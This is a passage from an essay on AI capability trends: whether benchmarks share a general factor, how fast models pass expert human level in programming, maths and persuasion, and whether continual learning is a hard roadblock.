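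Researchers often summarise models' benchmark scores by finding the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one sum accounts for most of the variation, the benchmarks share a common factor, much as people's results on different mental tests do.

| Analysis | Data | Share of variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
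| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |

The first figure comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which summarises Ilić and Gignac's study. The others come from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). In people, the largest factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

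But scores would rise together even without any transfer. Imagine a company with separate teams for maths and poker that never share anything. Both teams improve their part of the model every year, so later models are better at both. If T is the spread in scores that comes from this shared trend and N is the spread from each skill's own ups and downs, the correlation between the two scores is

r = T² / (T² + N²).

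When T is three times N, r is 0.9. With five such skills, the largest factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, or 92%. That is about what Krakauer found, although in this example practising one skill never improved another.

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives all the scores, and the "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately because customers want them all. It sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller factor in the scores. Models that scored high on this factor were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, but this had not made its models exceptional at maths.

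Krakauer reports that the largest factor explained 92% of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% once reasoning models arrived. The drop could mean models were becoming more specialised, but the 64% figure is based on only four models. Those models were also released close together, so there was less shared improvement over time to raise the correlations between benchmarks.

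A better test would be to check whether the common factor still predicts scores on a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that outsiders don't know what the models have been trained on. It doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on everything. In a contingent world, though, developers must pay for every gain on every benchmark, so general progress continues only while they can fund it.

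### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' spending shows how poorly their models generalise. The companies pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't near if they won't.

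Patel accepts that a company can train a model once to use common tools such as browsers and copy the skill to every user, which is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel answers that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody can afford a new training project for every small part of every job, whereas a human assistant learns from a few corrections.

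Companies also have a short-term commercial reason to train Excel skills. A company that expects a general learner in three years still wants customers until then, and training that pays for itself in a few months is worth buying. So the spending is weak evidence about how soon companies expect a general learner.

The strongest reply to the dilemma is that advance training may itself produce a general learner. A reader of Patel's essay suggested that training in enough varied environments could teach models to act in the world, much as pretraining gave them common sense. The resulting agent could enter an unfamiliar workplace, work things out as it went and keep notes. The results of Xi and colleagues are some evidence against this, because practice in one environment helped so little in the others. But training in five environments one at a time is a poor test of training in thousands together.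 After pretraining on a huge variety of text, GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its context window, an ability that would have been hard to predict from a model trained on five books.

Patel's argument is stronger on the other half of the dilemma, because he counts a system as AGI only if it can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A model probably couldn't do that without learning each workplace's habits. He expects it to take perhaps another 5 to 10 years for models to learn on the job as well as humans do.

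Some people expect to get there sooner by first training an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. The same reader answered that the system would only have to speed up ordinary research. If it did the programming and helped analyse experiments, the remaining work might take 1 to 3 years instead of 5 to 15.

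The reader also suggested that tens of thousands of copies of a model could report what they found difficult at work, build the missing environments themselves and train on them. Each skill might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but the copies could collect it faster than a person learns. Transfer would then matter much less, because the models would do the piecemeal work that engineers do now. As the reader conceded, this approach would not help with a skill such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

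## From average to expert to superhuman

Suppose developers can train any skill they choose, directly or through transfer. Premise 4 is the further claim that improvement won't stop when a model reaches the level of the best people. The commenter's sequence, from the 80th percentile to the 99th to superhuman, makes the last step look short because only one percentile remains after the 99th.

### Percentiles and distance

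Competitive programming has a better scale. Codeforces, a Russian website, holds contests in which people write programs to solve algorithmic problems, and software tests each program. After every round the site updates the contestants' ratings with a version of the Elo system from chess, as *FAIR* (2025) explains. In the standard Elo system, the share of games that player A should win against player B is

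1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten wins for every loss, whether the players are beginners or masters.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives both ratings and percentiles for its models in simulated Codeforces contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
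| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi (o1 with extra coding practice) | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with its full search strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1-preview gained 450 rating points and 51 percentiles over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 510 points but less than two percentiles over the best version of o1-ioi. By the Elo formula, o3 should beat that version about 95% of the time, slightly more often than o1-preview should beat GPT-4o. The percentile gains differ so much because most contestants have middling ratings, so a small improvement in that range overtakes many people, while a model near the top has few left to overtake.

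*CodeElo* (2025) lists the ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024. The 1st percentile was 348 and the 80th was 1418, so the commenter's 80th-percentile coder was closer in rating to the worst users than to o3. The same list puts GPT-4o's rating of 808 at about the 31st percentile. OpenAI reported the 11th, presumably because it compared GPT-4o with a different group of contestants.

The climb was therefore longer than the commenter implied, but OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 in less than a year. OpenAI attributes the gains from o1-preview to o3 mainly to more reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for premise 4 up to expert level, because one method took the models from the middle of the ranking nearly to the top.

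In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Since models can now get every problem right, contests of this kind can no longer show how far ahead of people they are.

### How long machines took in other fields

Before language models, machines usually needed decades to get from beginner to champion. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) describes an argument that this should happen almost instantly. According to the argument, the brains of the slowest and cleverest people are almost identical, so the human range must be a narrow band among possible minds. AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, checked this against the historical record.

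| Task | Stretch measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman, 1957 to 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman, before 1987 to 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional, 1998 to 2018 | About 21 years |
| Diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person, 2012 to 2015 | 3 years |

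Chess has the most detailed record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program at a rating of about 800 in 1957, though this figure comes from a graph whose data nobody could trace. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating on record of 2882.

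Programs had gained about 43 points a year up to that point. From 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3558, they gained about 47 a year. Ratings from computer and human games aren't perfectly comparable, but there is no sign that progress slowed at the level of the best person. Premise 4 predicts this, and it makes sense, because nothing in the rules of chess limits programs to Magnus Carlsen's level.

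The durations vary partly because the beginner and upper levels are set differently for each task. For ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows, the beginner level was the median score of five people who tried it for AI Impacts. The upper level was the score of a single trained annotator, who had an error rate of 5.1%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) notes that people don't practise this task much, so nobody knows how good a talented specialist could become. If thousands of people had trained for it since childhood, the human range would be wider and machines would have taken longer to cross it.

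The speed of progress also depends on the method of improvement. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, puts the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware at 30 to 60 points. At that rate, it would take 35 to 70 doublings to cover the 2,100 points from beginner to Rybka through hardware alone. Grace suggests that general AI might progress faster if it improved through better algorithms or more training data.

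A reader of her essay added that chess ratings mix general ability with years of practice, so they exaggerate the differences in people's general ability. A language model starts with general knowledge from pretraining and then needs only practice. That would help explain why the OpenAI models climbed most of the Codeforces ranking in months.

The record is less useful for timing each step. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to measure how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average and from average to superhuman, but its author changed the plan, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. The eye disease figure is at least a reason not to assume that the last stretch is quick. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the systems started just below expert level and still took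 around ten years to reach it.

### The imitation ceiling

Pretraining may make it hard for models to surpass human level, because it rewards them for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. For example, a model that perfectly predicted the moves in mediocre chess games would play mediocre chess.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training small models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models received the moves and the results but not the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

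The first two models beat their teachers only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its predictions. If pᵢ is the model's original probability for move i, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players it learned from did. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such a model can't outperform the best of those players. But if 40% of the players find the good move in some position and 30% make each of two different blunders, the model finds the good move 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature works like a vote, which the good move wins because the players' errors are split between different moves.

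The vote picks the wrong move when more players make the same mistake than find the good move. If 40% fall into the same trap and only 30% find the good move, the same setting reduces the good move's share to 5%. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, the moves in the third model's data were less varied.

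Zhang and colleagues also show mathematically that a model can outperform all its teachers when each of them is good at something different. Ordinary chatbots already exceed any individual in this way, since no professor could pass exams in as many subjects. But averaging can't supply an idea that none of the teachers had, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence of solutions beyond those of a human expert. The models also had a lot of room to surpass their teachers, because a rating of 1500 is about average.

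### Does practice add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation because it rewards results, whether or not a person would have produced them. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that in October 2017, a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, which gives it both wins and losses to learn from at every stage. When a language model practises on fixed problems, the difficulty doesn't adjust in this way, and the model learns nothing from the problems it always fails.

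Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities in this way or only become more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals. Training had also narrowed the range of problems the models could solve given enough attempts.

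An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The new model is much better for a user who samples one answer, but a user who can sample 256 answers and check them all would prefer the old model.

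The results from 2026 are more favourable. Cheng and colleagues saw this narrowing in maths, but not on a task at which the untrained Qwen model rarely succeeded. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) deliberately widened the range. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Success rates rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both with one attempt and with 256.

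This result gives premise 4 only limited support because it depends on a teacher. Guidance helps a model catch up with someone who already knows how to solve the problem, and no such person exists for problems beyond the best human's ability.

However, the claim that the reasoning was "already present" is also weaker than it sounds, because even a program that plays random legal moves has some chance of playing any game ever recorded. If it chooses among 30 moves each turn, it will produce a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries. The self-taught AlphaGo started from random play, and training did more than make it more reliable. The important question is whether each round of practice brings slightly harder problems within reach, as it did in Go until well past human level. The 2025 experiments show that training on a fixed set of problems can fail to do this, but not that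 reinforcement learning can't do it.

### Longer search

A system can also exceed its usual level by making many attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each problem, the system generated 10,000 candidate programs but could submit only 50. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI removed the limit and submitted all 10,000, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal.

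The system had therefore generated many of the right programs but couldn't identify them. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions. During training it had learned to write slow, simple programs and use them to check its faster ones.

Search, like practice, thus depends on recognising success, and the two can reinforce each other. When a long search finds a solution, developers can train the model on it, so the next search starts from a stronger model. In principle, this can continue past human level wherever a program can judge the result. It takes much more compute if each further step requires many more attempts.

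### Mathematics

Mathematics suits this approach because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. Progress has been fast. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for people under 20, Google's system solved four of the six problems in 2024. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points in 2025.

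In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), said that their models had scored a perfect 42 at the IMO. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report, says that seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. An American investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that he ran his own test and used AI agents as graders.

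A score of 42 ties a model with seven teenagers, but it can't show whether the model is better than they are, because 42 is the maximum. Unsolved problems don't have that limit, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 questions, for their difficulty and importance, from those associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian who posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996. A model has one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step.

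GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The effort cost over $220,000, although no single solution cost more than $1,384. Success seemed to depend much more on the problem than on luck. Astra solved the original two problems in all ten of its attempts, while all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed. This suggests an average chance of less than 2% per attempt on the unsolved problems, so trying again on this scale would be a poor use of money.

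The score of 2 out of 68 isn't comparable to a perfect olympiad score, because Bloom picked only problems that nobody had solved. A mathematician given 72 hours for each would very probably have solved none. The test also demands more than mathematics normally does, because proofs must be written in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points, took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

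Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Those results are weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds, because they come without a fixed budget or a list of problems chosen in advance. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* had made the same criticism of an earlier announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems but didn't say how many.

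Even so, no person had achieved these results. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically" how people do mathematical research. Premise 4 now has direct support in the case of proving well-defined statements. The models surpass the best people on some problems but still can't solve most of the hard ones.

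### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by how far people change their minds, though it looks like a harder case because no program can check an argument's effect on a listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured these changes, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted participants' agreement, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how many more points the AI systems shifted it.

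| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to their results. The most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

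This scale extends beyond the best person, so it measures how far apart performers are as well as how they rank. The best individual scores about five points above the average member of the public, and AI scores another four points above that.

The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more, and faster. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted AI.

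The same question came up years earlier with StarCraft. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar compares less well with professionals when it is barred from giving commands faster than a person can. Whether speed should count depends on the purpose. Speed is no evidence that the AI understands listeners better than a champion debater does. But a political campaign that sends text messages has no reason to slow its AI down, and for that purpose the AI is already superhuman.

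The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7. Months later, the effect on donations was undetectable. In a follow-up to the other experiments, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

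These were text conversations between strangers, with people who had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. This research also did not measure the advantage that a friend or a family doctor has.

### Superhuman by what standard?

Elo ratings, donations and unsolved problems can all measure performance beyond that of the best person. Many skills in premise 4 have no such scale. AI Impacts notes that for diabetic eye disease, the correct answer usually comes from pooling several experts' opinions. Suppose the panel is wrong about 5% of the images. A perfect system would score 95%, while a system that copied all the panel's mistakes would score 100%. Researchers would have to follow the patients and see who lost their sight to find out which system was better.

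Work that people grade by judgement has a similar limit. Most readers can recognise a better novel than they could write, so their preferences could train a model to write better than they do, and perhaps better than any living novelist. Once good critics can no longer tell which of two drafts is better, their preferences can't guide further training. Premise 4 may hold for novels too, but it would be hard to confirm, and developers would have little to train on.

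Even where a scale exists, doing well on a test is different from doing well on the job. Programs that read eye scans had matched experts in published tests. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that when researchers ran seven of them on 311,604 images from clinics for American veterans, the programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

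A contest removes much of what makes work difficult. The organisers write a complete problem, make sure it has a solution, and grade the answer within hours. An employee often has to find out what the problem is, and may learn only much later whether the solution worked. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents could do all the engineering but struggled with this part of the work.

The Erdős problems are closer to real research than olympiad problems are, but they also leave out part of it. Before any model started, Erdős or a colleague had thought of each question, Bloom had judged which ones were worth answering, and someone had translated them into exact statements. Mathematicians do all of this themselves, and there is no rating for skill at it.

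## Which gaps may be hard roadblocks

A hard roadblock is a gap that only a new method can close, while a slow gap will close with present methods, given enough time and money. It is hard to tell which kind a gap is while it is still open.

One sign of a hard roadblock is a score that stays flat despite developers' efforts to raise it, but a test that gives credit only for complete success may hide progress. Suppose a task has eight steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 30% to 60%. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.007% to 1.7%, so it would probably score zero both times on a test of 20 such tasks.

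A proof that present methods can't close a gap would be better evidence, if its assumptions fit real systems. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no language model can correctly answer every question that some computation could answer. For any list of models, they define a rule for correct answers that differs from each model's answers on at least one question. But people can't answer every such question either, so the proof doesn't identify anything that people can do and models can't.

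The clearest evidence that a gap was a hard roadblock is that it closed only after someone invented a new method. This evidence is not available until the gap has closed and the dispute over it has ended.

### The box in the pen

Machine translation is the classic case. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world working on it full time. By 1958 there were about 250, and he had come to think that most of them were pursuing an unattainable goal. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that this pen is a playpen, because many languages use a different word for the writing tool. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable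 program" would let a computer work this out.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field, had suggested that a machine could settle a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. The story doesn't mention those sizes.

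His colleagues first asked why they couldn't give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought that would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since people also infer endless further facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would. Bar-Hillel (1962) later reported that he and a small but growing minority saw no way out of the impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach".

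The obstacle remained after several changes of method. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neural translation systems on 1,200 ambiguous sentences that common sense resolves. The systems scored 60.1%, while guessing would score 50% because each sentence came with one right and one wrong translation.

By then, language models already did well on a similar test in English, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, and a pretrained language model with further training scored 90.1% in 2019. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and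 colleagues (2022) also credit large pretrained models with the success. However, systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without much common sense.

Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, found that Google Translate and DeepL translated "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box as *recinto*, an Italian word for an enclosure such as a sheep pen, while GPT-4 translated it as a writing pen. Farrell, a professional translator, still thinks Bar-Hillel was right. He also tested the systems on *Brian di Nazareth*, the Italian title of the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. None of the three could translate it back correctly, because that requires knowing that the Italian distributor had chosen a different title.

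Optimists can point out that a kind of program an expert once declared unimaginable now runs on phones. Sceptics can reply that this took about sixty years and an approach that nobody had in 1960. The sceptics are right about the methods of the time, because the pen example was a hard roadblock, as defined here, for hand-written rules and dictionaries.

Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but he assumed that someone would have to compile it. Weaver's idea of using neighbouring words also worked better than Bar-Hillel expected. In an illustration from *Machine Translation* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024), a statistical system gives "duck" next to "football" a 90% chance of meaning the movement and a 10% chance of meaning the bird. Language models extend this by learning how words are used together across trillions of words of other text, which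 is how they learn the sizes of boxes and playpens. An expert's failure to imagine a solution is therefore decent evidence that the methods of the day won't work, but poor evidence that later methods won't.

### Continual learning

Continual learning is the leading candidate today. It is the ability behind the zero for memory storage that both GPT-4 and GPT-5 received.

Developers have practical reasons to keep weights fixed after training. Serving many users with one set of weights costs far less than storing and running separate weights for each user. Developers also test a model before release, and a model that changed every day would need daily testing. *RADE* (2026) adds that people can sometimes extract memorised text from a model, so a company's secrets could leak if its documents were used to update weights shared with other customers.

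The technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases something old. All of a model's knowledge shares the same weights. Let L_old be the model's error on an old task and L_new its error on a new one. A small training step of size η on the new task changes the old error by about

−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new),

where each ∇ is the direction in weight space in which that error rises fastest. If the two tasks want the weights to move in similar directions, the product is positive and both errors fall. If they want opposite changes, the product is negative and the old error rises. The new examples contain nothing to warn the training program of the damage.

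There are several ways round this, and most of them leave the weights alone.

| Method | Where new information goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and summaries | Text that the model writes and rereads later | Leaves out whatever the model did not think to record |
| Retrieval | A store of documents that a program searches for relevant passages | The search has to find the right passage, and many skills are hard to write down |
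| Long context window | The full history stays in view | Cost grows with length, and the learning ends with the session |
| Weight updates | The model itself | Can erase old skills, and each change needs testing |

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) argued that the first three are poor substitutes for what employees do. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, and they didn't improve as a person would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, but no instructions would be good enough for a student to play Charlie Parker just from reading them.

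Patel noticed that models do learn within a session. When he rewrote the bad paragraphs they first drafted for an essay, their suggestions for the next one became good, but they lost what they had learned about his taste when the session ended. Summaries preserved only part of it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo a hard-won optimisation because its summary omitted the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped the day he wrote, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more training data for each job.

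Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that reinforcement learning could work much as learning on the job does. People notice from a colleague's comment or their own judgement that something went well or badly, and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. He also doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful work. At the time, models were failing to match what people do in three hours of software engineering, which is too short for much learning on the job.

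A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, described how the gap could close without a breakthrough. Developers would fine-tune a model weekly, and later daily, on new data from its work. This would be clumsy at first and improve over time.

Experiments on small models show both the promise of this plan and its drawbacks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model six tasks in sequence. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of the first task. When each update also rehearsed some of the old material, it retained 84.8%. But after the sequence with rehearsal, the model recalled only 31.0% of 3,000 facts, while a model that learned them all at once recalled 61.2%. The updates also damaged what the model had learned in pretraining. Its scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three of four general tests and by 13.7 points on the fourth, HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

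Some forgotten knowledge may still be in the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. Later updates sometimes stopped a model from using an earlier fact in its answers, even though the model still gave that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. In the same experiments, varied examples of a fact helped a model use it in new questions more than repetition did.

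Another comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), tested improved prompts, supervised training, reinforcement learning and compressed context on a stream of changing tasks. Reinforcement learning was best at adapting to changed facts but performed worse when the rewards were noisy, as feedback at work usually is. Compressing the context saved computing power but did not make the models much better at learning new tasks.

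Making models larger may not reduce catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier research in which forgetting got worse as models grew, though it also lists remedies, such as restricting each update to a small set of added weights. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, considers the problem "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. He also thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He has a stake in both claims because he has founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

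By autumn 2026, companies were selling partial solutions. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep context across projects and continue working after the user leaves, and Meta's Muse, which remembers details about its user. These features preserve information but don't make the agent more skilled. The start-up Trajectory goes further and retrains open models on feedback from the customer's workplace. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory has 18 employees, a valuation of $300 million, and customers that include the legal AI company Harvey, but gives no measurements of how much the retrained models improve.

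This looks more like a gap that will close slowly than a hard roadblock. Rehearsal, an old technique, raised retention more than fourfold. But nobody has shown a model that learns a job for six months, keeps its other skills and ends up as good as a person who did the same.

Even that model would have to wait for some of its experience. The programmer ezyang writes in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* that an engineer has to release a feature to learn what happens when it reaches users. A newly hired senior engineer reads code, talks to people and does small tasks before starting a big project. ezyang expects AI progress on long tasks to depart from its trend once a task needs more context than the surrounding software can supply on the spot.

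### Learning from few examples

Lasting memory is of little use to a model that needs five thousand corrections to learn something, because an employee may correct an assistant only five times. Learning from few examples is therefore part of the same problem, and possibly the harder part.

Training deliberately moves the weights only slightly on each example, because a large step would disturb everything else the model has learned. As a result, the model learns little from each one. Reinforcement learning is limited further because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and an average of only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Even if the task is a month-long project, the model gets at most one bit from the reward. A person who fails at such a project usually has some idea why, and learns from that too.

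Machines learn from far more experience than people do. In just the first stage of its training, DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated 971,000 recorded StarCraft games. At ten minutes each, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. By comparison, teenagers learn to drive in less than 100 hours.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, regards this as a fundamental problem. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, because evolution might have prepared them for seeing and walking but can't have prepared them for programming. He thought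 it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

LeCun argues that children in fact learn from a lot of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, that is about 10¹⁴ bytes, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text provides too little information, and that AI should learn how the world works from video by predicting an abstract representation of what happens next rather than every pixel. But children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data, so its quantity can't explain the difference between children and language models.

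The main reply to both is that models already learn quickly within their context window. Gemini 1.5 Pro translated Kalamang after reading one textbook, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. A few years ago, sceptics cited puzzles like these as something language models could not learn. However, the games are small, and their rules fit in a context window. Opus 5's uneven results on Ning's puzzles also suggest that part of the skill depends on having practised something similar.

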